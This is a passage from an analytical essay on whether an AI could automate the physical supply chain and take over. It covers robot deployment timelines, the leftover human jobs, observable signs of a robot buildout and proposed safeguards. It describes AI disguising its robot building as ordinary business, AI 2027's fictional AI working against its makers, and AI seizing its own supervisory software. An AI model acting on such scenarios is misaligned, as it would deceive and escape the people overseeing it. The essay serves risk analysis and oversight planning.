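Lee gives the example of Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. When he saw them at a university around 2020, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from common. Lee blames some mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and low profits. Self-driving cars have also taken years to spread since the technology began to work. He expects 10–20 years between a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots.

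He also thinks experience would be hard to replace. He suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is valuable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is stronger for chip plants, where the profits are large, than for the thousands of small suppliers whose work hardly anyone has a reason to record.

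Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. If so, companies seeking profit would pay for most of the machines an AI needed, but some tasks throughout the supply chain would still require people.

If people still held 1% of the 12 million physical jobs in the American case, 120,000 workers would remain. Even at the high estimate of $472,600 per job, replacing them would cost only about $57 billion. But these would be the jobs that robots did worst, and for some of them no suitable robot might exist. An AI would have to get robots developed for work that people did more cheaply, at mines, pumping stations and small workshops in many countries, and that would be harder to disguise as ordinary business.

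Companies might automate some of the remaining tasks anyway if workers became scarce or expensive, or if general-purpose robots became very cheap. Cotra expects AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers to race to automate themselves, and she doubts that regulation or other obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. Her argument applies better to AI and chip companies than to copper mines.

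### What people would see

A programme to build enough robots for American industry would be impossible to hide. At Denain and Rivière's figure for output per square foot, making 2.7 million humanoids a year would take about 30 million square feet of factory floor, equal to five or six buildings the size of Tesla's in Texas. Anyone can already follow Tesla's new robot factory there through drone footage.

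Parts orders would give the earliest warning of such a programme. It would need more than five times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world now makes, and suppliers would have to order grinding machines well before they could deliver the reducers. Permits and grid connections would also leave public records in most countries.

Electricity use would reveal less. Eight million robots, each drawing 0.7 kilowatts while working, would use about 4 gigawatts on average, and their servers would need perhaps another gigawatt on Binder's central assumption. Together they would account for about 1% of American electricity use. The mills and mines that supply materials for the robots would use far more than that, but they already use far more today.

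None of these signs would show whose purposes the robots served. A factory making robots for carmakers looks the same as one making them for an AI that plans to use them later. Permit requirements also do little to stop a factory that officials want. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman accepts that building restrictions have made housing in New York and San Francisco far more expensive. But China and Dubai build very quickly, and he expects more places to allow construction when the rewards are high enough.

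Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people could always act on them in time. He compares this to a civil war, in which people who have avoided hopeless attacks start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI could survive without people, because people will still do some jobs and it won't be clear how easily robots could replace them.

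Even a clear warning might not stop construction. In AI 2027, a newspaper publishes evidence that the leading AI may be working against its makers, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is two months behind. People probably lose their last chance of control in December 2027, a year before the zones reach a million robots a month. This is fiction, but it fits Shulman's view that the decisive loss of control could come early, when AI systems take over the software meant to supervise them, and counting factories would not reveal that loss.

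Lee would respond by not letting AI control weapons or other key infrastructure. One of his readers suggested requiring repair robots to take orders only from an operator on site, who could supervise up to ten robots. Another reader objected that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a robot was secretly connected to the internet, and proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, because dexterity is easier to see.

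Requiring one human operator for every ten robots would be cheap. At $25 an hour, the operator would add $2.50 to the cost of each robot-hour and lengthen the payback time for a human-level robot from about 4.8 months to 5.4. Governments would find a ban on dexterous robots much harder to maintain, because it would give up most of the $450,000 that each robot could save.
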